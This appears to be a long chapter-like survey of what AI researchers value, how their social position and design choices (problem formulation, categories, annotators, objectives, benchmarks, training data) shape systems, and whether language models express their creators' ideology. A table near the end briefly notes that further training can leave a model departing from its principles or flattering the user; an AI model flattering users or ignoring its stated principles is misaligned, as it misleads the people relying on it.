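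For Jeffrey, the probability can be objective but the decision to treat cannot. Betz would count the statement of probability as free of values if it also gave the range of uncertainty and the assumptions behind it. Rudner thought objectivity lay "at least in becoming precise about what value judgments are being" made, so he would want to know which errors the laboratory had tried hardest to avoid. Douglas would ask the same, and would not call a figure objective if someone had adjusted it because they preferred the answer.

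Haraway would call the figure objective if the people who produced it could say whose records it came from, what their instruments could not detect, and who would be accountable for it. Harding would want them to have asked, from the position of the patients the hospital serves worst, why they chose to predict this outcome.

Longino would judge objectivity by whether competent outsiders can examine the method, whether those outsiders include people likely to see what its makers missed, and whether anything changes when they object. She would not call a single figure objective, or the person who calculated it. By her standard, a company that keeps its risk score secret cannot claim that the score is objective, however careful and fair-minded its staff are.

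## What do AI researchers value, and how do we know?

Harding asks researchers to examine the assumptions that everyone around them shares, but people rarely notice such assumptions and almost never write them down. A cultural code is a shared assumption that members of a group, such as a profession, follow, usually without stating it. Mathematicians, for example, write "we" in single-author papers, and few could say when they learned to.

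Asking people what their code of values is doesn't work very well, since they may not know they have one. An outsider can live among them and watch what they do, which is ethnography. Researchers can also read many of a group's writings and mark what each passage presents as desirable, which social scientists call coding. Long interviews may reveal the code through what people consider too obvious to explain. Surveys reach far more people, but they capture only the opinions people know they hold. Researchers have used all of these methods to study the AI profession, beginning with ethnography in the 1980s.

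### Forsythe among the builders of expert systems

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied people who built expert systems, programs that were supposed to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Such a program might contain a rule that a patient with certain symptoms and a certain test result probably has a particular infection. To get the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into code. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, described what went wrong in these interviews. Some of the trouble was poor interviewing technique, and some lay in how the engineers understood the task. (Bruce Buchanan was himself a leading builder of expert systems, so this was not simply an attack from outside.)

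Forsythe noticed that the engineers used the word "work" only for "what they think of as 'real AI': building systems" (quoted in Widder, 2024, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*). They didn't count writing grant applications, going to meetings, or interviewing the experts, though they found the interviews boring but necessary. They also left the secretaries and administrators, who were women, out of what they called "the lab".

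Her article *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) connects this habit with the systems' failures. The engineers were just as selective about the experts' work as about their own. A doctor's day might include ringing a colleague for advice or noticing that a patient is too frightened to answer properly. An engineer who doesn't count such things as work in his own job is unlikely to ask a doctor about them. The resulting programs left out part of what experts do, and they failed in real situations. The engineers called this falling off the "knowledge cliff" and considered it a purely technical problem.

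The engineers had a similarly narrow idea of knowledge. Roy's student essay *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation* summarises Forsythe's findings that the engineers assumed interviews alone could capture knowledge, a single expert could supply it, and it would be valid everywhere. Forsythe called this general tendency the "deletion of the social".

Roy reasonably objects to her explanation. Anyone who puts knowledge into a formal system must first decide what kinds of things exist and how to reason about them, and those decisions bias what goes in. So the rule format may have excluded the social side of medicine no matter who used it, and the engineers' culture may have had little to do with it. This could explain much of what the programs lacked. It is less convincing about the word "work", because the engineers were just as selective when they described their own days, which they didn't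 have to do in rules.

### Whose knowledge the early systems took as a model

Forsythe asked what the engineers counted as knowledge, and Adam (1998), in *Artificial Knowing*, asked whose knowledge it was. She examined two flagship projects, Cyc and Soar. Cyc's builders tried to give a computer common sense by typing in facts one by one. Soar was a general problem solver that used if-then rules. Adam argued that the builders of both projects took a Western professional man as their model of someone who knows things, without ever saying so.

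Her argument depends partly on a distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how", which she also uses in an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge*. Someone who knows that Paris is in France can say so in a sentence, but someone who knows how to soothe a baby mostly can't put that knowledge into words. Rule-based AI could readily represent the first kind of knowledge but very little of the second. *Expert Systems*, a student project on Adam's book, repeats one of her examples, in which Soar could handle a chess problem but would break down if asked for the most efficient way to cook and fetch the children from school.

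This is an interpretation of two systems, and convenience could partly explain Adam's example. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, so an engineer of any background might have programmed it first. But convenience doesn't explain why so many of the people who programmed chess took skill at it as a sign of intelligence and never thought of running a household that way.

### One hundred influential papers

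Forsythe and Adam each looked closely at a small part of the field. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) counted the values expressed in the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. They reasoned that highly cited papers reflect a field's values and that newcomers learn those values from them. Conference papers are also short, so researchers have to choose what to emphasise.

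The six researchers defined a value as a property that people consider desirable in machine learning research. They started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature. They then read ten papers sentence by sentence, adding to the list whenever a sentence praised something new, and argued until they all agreed. Next, they coded the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of every paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. For example, they marked a sentence about "efficient algorithms" as promoting efficiency. They also graded each paper on how well it connected its project to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm.

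| What the coders found | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a societal need | 32% |
| At least some justification of the link to that need | 15% |
| A rigorous justification of the link | 4% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |
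| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Some of the papers that did not mention harm presented methods for identifying people in images, swapping faces or generating video. Only one of the two papers that mentioned harm discussed it.

The reliability of these figures depends on the coding. Pairs of coders independently marked 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they checked each sentence for 75 values, nearly all of them absent from any given sentence, so two coders could agree most of the time by marking nothing. After correcting for chance, their agreement about which values a paper contained was 0.45, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much more closely about which values were the most common.

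The published examples show why single sentences are hard to classify. In one, researchers admit that their paper "does not address the test loss." The coders marked this sentence as promoting generalization, which is defensible because the admission suggests that the researchers think the paper should address it. But the coders also marked a sentence explaining that the lower layers of a neural network "detect simple features" as promoting simplicity, which looks like a plain mistake.

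Each percentage is a share of papers, and a paper counted as valuing performance if even one of the roughly 35 sentences it contributed expressed that value. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the researchers cared about performance. The low figures are more informative because the threshold was so easy to meet. The coders looked for justice and autonomy and found neither in any of the 100 papers.

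Birhane and colleagues also recorded who wrote and funded the research. Between 2008/09 and 2018/19, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with an author from one of the big technology firms rose from 13% to 47%. The share with either a company author or corporate funding rose from 45% to 79%. Universities were still involved in 81% of the later papers. Of all the papers with a university author, 80% had one from a university in the world's top 50 for computer science. The most cited papers seem more likely than the rest to have company authors. An earlier automated count of all papers at the two conferences found company authors on only 30% to 35% in 2019.

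Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's leading values, as researchers now apply them, concentrate power in organisations that already have it. Their best evidence is that researchers valued needing few resources in only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency. In most of the others, they wanted to save computing power so that they could train something larger. But the conclusion about power is an interpretation of the papers, and the counts alone don't establish it. A faster method also helps a student with one computer, even if no paper mentions that benefit. And since Birhane and colleagues leave comparisons between years to later work, their study can't show whether the field's values changed as company money came in.

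### What a paper can reveal about its authors

Many engineers will reply that performance is a legitimate aim. The inventor of a stronger bridge cable doesn't have to justify wanting strength, and a proof about projecting vectors has no obvious bearing on justice. Every discipline has values by the coders' definition, and accuracy is one of the epistemic values that the value-free ideal permits. So the finding that papers praise accuracy doesn't refute the claim that the field is neutral in the sense philosophers argue about.

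Birhane and colleagues' better argument is about how researchers measure performance. The papers consistently report the average over individual predictions, counting each one equally. Suppose a test set contains 900 people from a large group and 100 from a small one. One model is right for 96% of the large group and 60% of the small, so it scores 92.4% overall. Another is right for 92% and 90%, and scores 91.8%. A researcher who reports only the average will call the first model better, although it is wrong for four in ten members of the small group. That preference may be justified, but someone has to justify it. Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of other weightings in any of the 100 papers.

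A more awkward objection is that a paper contains only what its authors chose to say. Researchers write for reviewers, and one who privately worries about surveillance may leave it out of an eight-page paper because no reviewer will ask about it. Birhane and colleagues accept this and argue that papers show what authors believe their community rewards. Those shared beliefs are close to a cultural code, so the objection does little to weaken claims about the profession, but it does rule out conclusions about what individual researchers privately care about.

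The conferences have since changed their requirements, and NeurIPS now makes authors fill in a checklist on ethics and social impact. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper about why neural networks work on new data, answers that the work is foundational and has no known direct path to a specific social impact. That is a fair answer for a paper like this, but the checklist would complicate any attempt to repeat the 2021 study. Because the form requires an answer, few papers would now leave out any mention of harm, whether or not their authors had given it more thought.

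The coders describe their team as multi-racial, with members from machine learning, philosophy, critical theory and community organising, and acknowledge that other people might have found somewhat different values in the same sentences. Their outlook probably made little difference to whether they saw a mention of harm, on which paired coders agreed well. Their outlook matters more to the claim that performance and efficiency serve the powerful. They have published all their annotations, so a sceptic can recode the papers, which is the kind of criticism Longino's conditions are meant to allow.

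Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, came closest to repeating the study on a large scale. They coded 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, listed words that signalled each value, and searched for those words in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Those in computer architecture and operating systems stressed performance and efficiency, so AI seems to share its emphasis on performance with older branches of engineering. Researchers in interdisciplinary fields, such as human-computer interaction and computational biology, wrote more about openness and less about novelty. These differences between neighbouring fields suggest that what researchers praise depends partly on the customs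 of their field. *Research Borderlands* (2025) has used the same ten values to compare how research communities write.

In the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts over the decade, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as authors stating their values more clearly. But abstracts have little room for doubts or harms, and the data end in 2022, just as language models were becoming popular. Simple classifiers that Birhane and colleagues trained on their annotations did badly on most values, and the researchers warn that such automated methods favour whatever authors state in obvious words. The word lists did considerably better, perhaps because ten broad values are easier to recognise than dozens of narrow ones.

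### Values in datasets and in the measure of progress

Machine learning researchers compare their models on shared datasets called benchmarks, so the people who make a benchmark influence what other researchers try to achieve. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bringing the People Back In* that critics had paid much attention to what these datasets contained, such as too many White and male faces, but much less to why people had built them that way. The researchers proposed studying the history of benchmarks and the values of their makers.

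Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton studied the values behind computer vision datasets in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021). They collected about 500 image and video datasets, now public as the *Computer Vision Values Dataset* (2021), and coded 114 of the publications that introduced them. They concluded that dataset makers put efficiency ahead of care, for instance by collecting images quickly and cheaply with little thought for the people in them. The makers also preferred supposedly universal categories to ones that suited a particular setting, presented their data as impartial while saying little about who had chosen or labelled it, and treated building models as more important than looking after data. This last preference closely resembles the one Forsythe saw in engineers who found interviewing experts boring.

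The conclusions rest on documentation, so they have the same weakness as the study of conference papers. A team may have taken great care over consent without writing about it. But if nobody in a field thinks such care is worth reporting, that is evidence about what the field rewards.

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) argues that values can also influence which kinds of model the field pursues. Its example is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The rise of deep learning is usually explained by its better performance. In 2012, the only deep learning entry in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, misclassified 16.4% of the images, about ten percentage points less than the runner-up. Within two years, nearly every entrant was using deep learning.

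Dotan and Milli ask why this victory mattered so much, when one research group had already won four computer vision contests with deep learning in the previous sixteen months to much less excitement. They think the size of ImageNet was an important part of the answer. In 2010 the contest had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while its better-established predecessor had fewer than 20,000 images in 20. Some kinds of model do better than others with little data but fall behind as data accumulate, so the winner depends on how much data the contest provides. When researchers treated ImageNet as the contest that mattered, they also accepted that they should judge models with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning best.

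Companies then built software and chips for deep learning, which made it still more attractive. The computing power used to train leading models doubled about every two years before 2012 and every three or four months afterwards. Dotan and Milli argue that by preferring conditions that suited deep learning, researchers also took a position, mostly without discussing it, on who could afford to do research, how much energy it should use and how much personal data it should collect.

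Their account shows that people chose the standard for judging methods, but it is weaker evidence that this choice unfairly favoured deep learning. In 2020 they noted that deep learning did less well at logical reasoning, and it has since become very good at that too. This success would be hard to explain if the standard had merely been chosen to suit deep learning. The drawbacks they list could still be real, because a method can give the best predictions and still leave most of the research to a few rich companies.

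### Why engineers call ethics subjective

Interviews can reveal attitudes that never appear in published papers. Between 2021 and 2023, Widder interviewed 75 people who worked in or around AI, 57 of them men, and often asked which tasks excited them and which felt like a chore. The chore they named most often was the paperwork for releasing a new system, including ethics questionnaires and model cards (short documents describing what a model is for and where it may fail). After one engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the procedure for one product, her colleagues expected her to do it for every product.

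This may show only that engineers dislike forms. Another engineer's complaint better explains why they give ethics a lower status. He objected that much of a model card was "subjective", because if he gave the same model and data to somebody else, "his answer might be different". His team was therefore writing software to fill in the cards with calculated numbers, so that it was "objectively looking at it", although somebody on the team still had to decide which numbers to calculate. By "objectively", he meant that the result should be the same whoever produces it. An accuracy score meets that standard but a judgement about harm usually doesn't, so he treated disagreement about harm as a defect to remove.

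Widder also describes a woman of colour who was developing a virtual reality product that showed users a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours, first citing research on how diversity attracts customers and then describing what it was like to see white hands in place of her own. Her colleagues told her that nobody had asked for the feature, and in the end they made the hands grey. Widder takes this as a team dismissing knowledge because it came from personal experience. The company might say the decision was about cost, but it would still be odd for her colleagues to say that nobody had asked when she had.

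Widder found many of his interviewees through other interviewees and did not ask everyone the same set of questions, so we can't tell from his study how common these attitudes are. He says openly that he believes all knowledge is situated and that the contrast between objective engineering and subjective ethics is false.

AI researchers also disagree with one another about values. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2023), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe two camps that formed as conferences began asking for ethics statements. Atomists see themselves as solving puzzles. They believe that scientists should report facts and let politicians and the public decide what to do with them, much as Jeffrey did, and they fear that mixing in values leads to dogma. Holists think that facts and values can't be separated, and that people who understand a technology better than the public does have a duty to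 speak up about it. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli place themselves at different points between the camps. They only sketch the dispute and don't estimate the size of each camp. The dispute still matters for the idea of a cultural code, because people who argue about an assumption in public are no longer following it without stating it.

### Who AI researchers are and how their views differ from the public's

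If social position affects what people notice, it matters who does the research. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe the field as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, most of them much richer than the average person in the world. They give no percentages, and their sources date from 2021 to 2024, so the description may be slightly out of date. They also cite the complaint that a handful of countries develop most AI. Western researchers who study fairness, for example, tend to think first of race and gender. A system used in India, which has 22 official languages, may also treat people differently by caste, religion or language, and a team that has never had to think about caste may not test for it.

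Casper and colleagues go further and suggest that such a community is likely to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. They base this mainly on the study by Birhane and colleagues, so their claim is subject to that study's limits. Demographic figures show who is missing from a field, but learning what the people in it think requires asking them.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts in the United States and more than 5,000 American adults, and it published the results in 2025. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, but only 36% of women did. This difference within one profession, whose members have broadly similar training, fits the idea that social position affects judgement, although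 the men and women may also have worked in different areas of AI. The experts and the public had similar views on regulation, and more than half of each group worried that the government would do too little.

Pew's figures don't show where the experts' optimism comes from. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make a career of it, so the experts may have held these opinions before they entered the field. Or they may have picked them up from their colleagues, as one would expect if the field has a cultural code. To tell which, someone would have to survey students before they enter the field and again some years later.

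## Through which design decisions do researchers' assumptions enter a system?

The values AI researchers express don't show where, or even whether, those values affect their products, because a researcher can value efficiency and still build a careful system. Tracing that influence means following a project from its aim to the finished system and examining each point where somebody could have chosen differently. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, point out that data science involves many discretionary choices that people often don't recognise as choices. One of the largest is what the computer should predict, which a team decides at the start.

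### Turning an aim into something to predict

In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people but has no direct measure of creditworthiness. Its data scientists may instead predict the chance that an applicant will miss a payment. Researchers call this translation of a goal into a prediction task "problem formulation".

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one such translation at an American company they call CarCorp. It collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. In 2017 it wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at the parent company and watched colleagues try to define "quality". The definition changed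 several times:

1. The business team agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules, so the task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.
2. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, which left too little data for matching.
3. Dealers cared a great deal about credit scores, so the team decided to predict those. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525.
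4. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The task became sorting people into those above 500 and those below.

Many people fell into the range that straddled 500, and the best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. The company halted the project.

Matching might still have led someone with a score of 480 to a lenient dealer, while the 500 threshold would have excluded that person even if dealers had lent to similar people before. But matching would also have learned the dealers' prejudices from their past decisions, and the threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually ignored. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer.

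Passi and Barocas conclude that business requirements, cost and the available data mattered much more than the moral beliefs of the data scientists or anyone else on the project. Nobody debated the project's ethics, but everyone assumed that a good lead was one that was good for the dealer. A team that started with borrowers' interests might have looked for the dealer offering each person the most affordable loan. CarCorp had little reason to do this because the dealers were its customers. Its business model therefore explains the assumption at least as well as any professional culture does.

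Sometimes the problem is the system's aim. Passi and Barocas also discuss American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have paid a poor student's full tuition and divide it among four richer students. If each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, the university gains $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model of applicants' willingness to pay would not help the poor student, but the university could instead aim for the most diverse class that would reach a certain graduation rate.

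### Drawing up the categories

Someone has to choose the categories that a classification system can assign. These might be genders or ethnic groups for a program that analyses faces, or garments for one that analyses clothes. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) interviewed technology workers who developed computer vision products, including engineers and researchers. They found that the workers relied on their own experience when they defined identity categories. Where a team lacked the relevant experience, its products could have harmful effects that it had not foreseen. The workers' employers and surroundings also affected how they thought about identity.

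This is more direct evidence than CarCorp provides that the social position of a system's builders affects its design. But interviews can't show that a different team, with the same client and deadline, would have drawn up a different list.

One alternative is to let the people a system will describe choose the categories. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, praise two image datasets whose makers asked native speakers to select the concepts and pictures. To show why this is needed, they imagine a shopkeeper who sells African bath sponges, searches for "sponge" and finds that only one picture out of a hundred resembles her product. They also suggest labelling objects by function, which would put her sponges in the same category as the more familiar kind. However, such a category may be too broad for a shopper who wants one particular kind.

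### Choosing annotators and writing their instructions

Annotators are people who label examples. A 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, a popular website for hiring them, found that 75% were in the United States and 16% in India, according to Mihalcea and colleagues. Where annotators live probably makes little difference when they label photographs of cats and dogs, but it matters more when they judge whether a comment is offensive.

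Maarten Sap and colleagues examined such judgements in two online studies, published in 2022 as *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked participants of varied backgrounds and politics to rate the toxicity of posts, some containing anti-Black language and others written in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the African American English posts as toxic. A filter trained mainly on these participants' ratings would tend to let anti-Black insults through and delete ordinary conversation in African American English.

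Developers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Suppose seven annotators from group A and three from group B judge a comment. If everyone in group A finds it offensive and nobody in group B does, it is labeled "offensive". If the team had hired three people from group A and seven from group B, the same comment would have been labeled "not offensive".

Real groups are rarely so united. If a share *a* of group A and a share *b* of group B find the comment offensive, and group A makes up a share *w* of the annotators, the expected share of votes for "offensive" is

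w × a + (1 − w) × b.

The table gives the expected number of votes out of ten.

| Group A: find it offensive | Group B: find it offensive | Votes with 7 from A, 3 from B | Votes with 3 from A, 7 from B | Does the expected majority change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 80% | 30% | 6.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 80% | 40% | 6.8 | 5.2 | No |

The mix of annotators matters most when groups disagree strongly and most of one group would apply a label that most of another would not. Developers may never notice the resulting slant, because the same pool of annotators usually labels the test examples too. As Passi and Barocas explain, a model that has learned a slant will look accurate when its developers test it on labels with the same slant.

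Researchers can detect the problem by asking other people to label the same examples. In a 2023 project called NLPositionality, Sebastin Santy and colleagues took 600 examples from existing datasets on hate speech and socially acceptable behaviour, and collected 16,299 new judgements from 1,096 people in 87 countries. They then compared each group's judgements with the original labels and with the outputs of several models. The match was closest for people who were Western, White, college-educated and younger, and weakest for some other groups, including non-binary people and people whose first language was not English.

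The participants were online volunteers, so they may not have been typical of their countries. The comparison shows whose judgement the label resembled, but not which group was right about a given comment. That resemblance would give a company that wants to moderate comments in 87 countries a good reason to re-examine its labels.

Assumptions also enter through the instructions given to data workers. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collected and labelled images. The workers' perspectives affected which images they collected and how they labelled them, but clients often expected them to be as quick and impartial as computers. Social biases resulted when the client's instructions ignored the workers' influence. For instance, an instruction to mark "formal clothing" leaves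 each worker to decide what counts as formal, which varies from place to place.

A client could say whose idea of formality it wants. It could also ask annotators to note how their background affected their answers, or record how the votes split. If seven annotators out of ten find a comment offensive, the label can be 0.7. But a website still has to decide whether 0.7 is enough to delete the comment, which depends on Rudner's question of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

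### Choosing the objective and the benchmark

The objective is the formula that scores how bad each error is during training. Suppose three patients have identical records and recover after 2, 3 and 13 days. If the objective squares each error, the best single prediction is the mean, 6 days. If it uses the absolute size of each error, the best prediction is the median, 3 days. A hospital planning its beds needs the mean, because predicting 3 days for each patient would give a total of 9 bed-days when they need 18. A patient who wants to know what usually happens may be better off with the median, since two of the three recovered within 3 days. The programmer has to choose an objective, and may simply use the software's default.

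Benchmarks can also carry cultural assumptions. Mihalcea and colleagues note that a reading comprehension test may require knowledge of Western literature, and that some standard bias tests depend on Western norms. A developer whose system passes such a test may wrongly conclude that it is ready for use anywhere.

Developers can set the standard for a good answer with people who know the place and the subject. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight free, non-profit services in seven countries, including one that answers health questions by text message for about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. They interviewed ten AI developers and seven specialists in fields such as medicine and farming. The specialists helped decide what counted as a correct or trustworthy answer, and the researchers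 conclude that such human work mattered more to safety and effectiveness than technical expertise alone.

The researchers chose projects that already had users, so the study can't show how often this approach fails. Two of its four authors had helped to build three of the services, though they took no part in the interviews. As at CarCorp, many of the constraints were practical. Developers had to allow for slow responses, users who could not read well, and institutions whose support a service needed to get past its pilot.

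### Choosing text, raters and principles for a language model

Developers of language models make the same kinds of decision on a larger scale, and much of the text they collect is in English. The opinion piece *Global AI cultures* (Natale, Biggio, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that models therefore tend to do better in English and to reflect other cultures less well. People with little or no internet access, who make up 37% of the world's population according to Mihalcea and colleagues, contribute hardly any text.

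Developers then decide what to remove from the data. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that a filter meant to remove harmful material from C4, a large collection of web text, also removed text in African American English and text by or about LGBTQ people. Natale and colleagues point out that some Indigenous communities don't want companies to train models on their words, which limits the obvious remedy of collecting more text from neglected groups. The Māori organisation Te Hiku Media instead builds language models under a licence that leaves the community in charge of its own data.

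The people who rate a model's answers raise the same problem as the ten annotators. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that developers usually combine raters' preferences into a single score, so the model learns nothing about where the raters disagreed. The researchers would prefer to give users more influence while they are using a model. To find out what users might want, they asked 12 people who used language models in research to keep a diary of answers that seemed wrong for the situation, and then discussed the entries with them in workshops. The participants complained mostly about answers that were unexpected, failed at the task or had the wrong tone, and seldom about breaches of abstract ethical principles. Sometimes they simply preferred not to use the model. The sample was small and came from the researchers' academic networks, so it can't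 show how common these complaints are, but a rater who sees one answer out of context would probably miss many of these problems.

Some companies publish the principles they write for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first. Within limits that OpenAI sets, the model should normally treat an instruction as the clearest sign of what the user wants. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations that no instruction covers.

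If OpenAI had put care first, a model that followed the document might question instructions more often, for the user's own good. This might protect someone in a crisis, but it would irritate an adult who had already made up their mind. Publishing the order of priorities lets outsiders object to it, as Longino's conditions require, though OpenAI still decides which objections to act on. However, Murray-Rust and colleagues cite evidence that models often fail to follow their written principles, and note that companies generally keep system prompts secret.

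### Whose values do language models express?

If all these decisions affect what a model says, models from different companies should express different views. Maarten Buyl and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, first released in 2024 and later extended. They asked nearly twenty models to describe about 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and, in a separate step, had the models rate how favourable the descriptions were. They then looked for patterns in the kinds of politician each model praised or criticised.

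Models from different parts of the world evaluated political figures differently. Some American models also differed from one another on progressive values, roughly as people had suspected from the companies' reputations. But the same model could give different evaluations in different languages.

These results don't fully support the paper's title. A model has the same creators whether it answers in Chinese or in English, so their ideology can't alone explain why the two answers differ. The text available in each language is a more likely cause. Differences between regions could also come from text, or from laws on what a chatbot may say. The differences among American models are better evidence that companies' decisions matter, because those companies share a main language and a legal system. But these differences don't show that ideology is the cause, because staff with similar politics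 could have produced different models by buying different data.

Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) gave five OpenAI models questions from international surveys of values and found that the models' answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer like someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries and territories. OpenAI has since replaced all five models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

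For *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave eight models the same questionnaire ten times each, without a system prompt. On some questions about worldview, all eight gave identical answers. The researchers then added a one-sentence prompt giving each model an identity. The philosopher prompt moved answers towards a more spiritual view of reality, and the tax accountant prompt moved them towards respect for hierarchy. A prompt describing a tax accountant who helped clients evade taxes changed more answers, and changed them more strongly, especially on moral and social questions. On the study's four broader scales, however, the philosopher prompt had no effect and the two tax prompts had only small effects.

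This stability contrasts with another 2026 result that Murray-Rust and colleagues cite, in which the framing of the context explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so both findings could be right, but together they make it risky to describe a model's values from a single questionnaire. The eight models might also have given identical answers for different reasons: their developers share a professional culture, they trained on much of the same text, or raters everywhere prefer similar answers.

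### A view from somewhere or from everywhere?

Murray-Rust and colleagues offer a way to separate these explanations. They argue that a model's position builds up in layers, as people choose the text, train the model, write the system prompt, design the interface and talk to the model. Each layer inherits material from the one below, and the people who make it may try to cover that material up. At every layer, they distinguish the position of the people who made it, the behaviour those people intended, and the behaviour that results. The table applies these distinctions to some of their examples.

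| Layer | Who shapes it | What they may intend | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Developers who write filters | To remove harmful writing | The filter also removes a dialect |
| Further training | Raters, safety teams and authors of principles | To make the model follow the principles | The model departs from them or flatters the user |
| System prompt | Businesses that build products | To give the model a new character | Its earlier character persists underneath |
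| Interface | Designers | To present answers clearly | People rely on confident answers, right or wrong |

Keeping the columns separate prevents some bad inferences. The harm C4's filter did to African American English does not prove that its makers disliked the dialect, and a company's published commitment to honesty does not prove that its model is honest. Buyl and colleagues measured how models behave, and they would need other evidence to show what the models' creators believe.

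Murray-Rust and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem wrong to apply the idea of positionality to a corporation's product, since feminist thinkers developed it partly to explain why people ignored knowledge from Black women and other marginalised groups. They also acknowledge that a model has lived no life and can't be held responsible for what it writes. They reply that the idea also applies to the opposite problem, because people give models more credit than they deserve, and knowing where an answer comes from helps to correct this.

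Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful about models. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the principles of a just society as if they didn't know their own class, race, sex or talents. People can't actually forget these things, but a language model has no inherited wealth, citizenship or childhood, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. It has also absorbed arguments from people in many different positions. Neuman suggests that a model might therefore approach impartiality by combining identities rather than removing them, as Rawls tried to do. He calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to Nagel's view from nowhere.

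Neuman presents this as a hypothesis, and he lists less flattering reasons why a model might sound impartial. It might be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking professionals, or using the language of fairness because raters rewarded it. He proposes testing these explanations by giving models problems about invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves.

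Suppose three equally large groups get 90, 60 and 15 points of welfare under an unequal policy, and 50, 45 and 40 under a level one. Someone who was equally likely to belong to any group and wanted the highest expected welfare would choose the unequal policy, because it averages 55 points against 45. Rawls gives priority to the worst-off, so his principle favours the level policy, which gives the Taves, the worst-off group, 40 points rather than 15. A model's choice would suggest which kind of reasoning it was following. The researcher could then apply a counterfactual swap by renaming the Taves after a real minority and keeping every number the same. If the model's choice changed, it would be reacting to the name.

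Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that even if human writing did represent everyone, no model learns from all of it. Developers take a sample, and raters and companies shape the result, so they call the supposed everywhere "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Neuman concedes that rich and well-connected people produce more of the text, that descriptions of marginalised groups often come from outsiders, and that training does not give every document equal weight. They therefore disagree mostly about whether the mixture is broad enough to be useful, which Neuman's tests could help to settle.

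Neuman also recommends running the tests on a model before and after its further training. A concern for the worst-off already present after pretraining would probably come from the text, while one that appeared later would point to the raters or the written principles. Developers could then change the mixture, for example by adding neglected moral traditions. But they would have to decide whether to weight voices by population, by vulnerability or equally, and Neuman sees no neutral way to choose.

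## Does the bias come from the people who build a system or from the data?

When a hiring model underrates women, people tend to blame either the programmers who wrote it or the records they trained it on. These explanations lead to different predictions. If programmers pass their own prejudices into their code, engineers who receive identical data should produce models with different amounts of bias, and women, members of minorities and people with weaker stereotypes should produce less biased models on average. If the data are at fault, nearly everyone who trains a model on them will get a biased result, and better data will help no matter who writes the code. Which explanation a company believes will affect whether it changes how it hires or trains programmers or spends the money on data.

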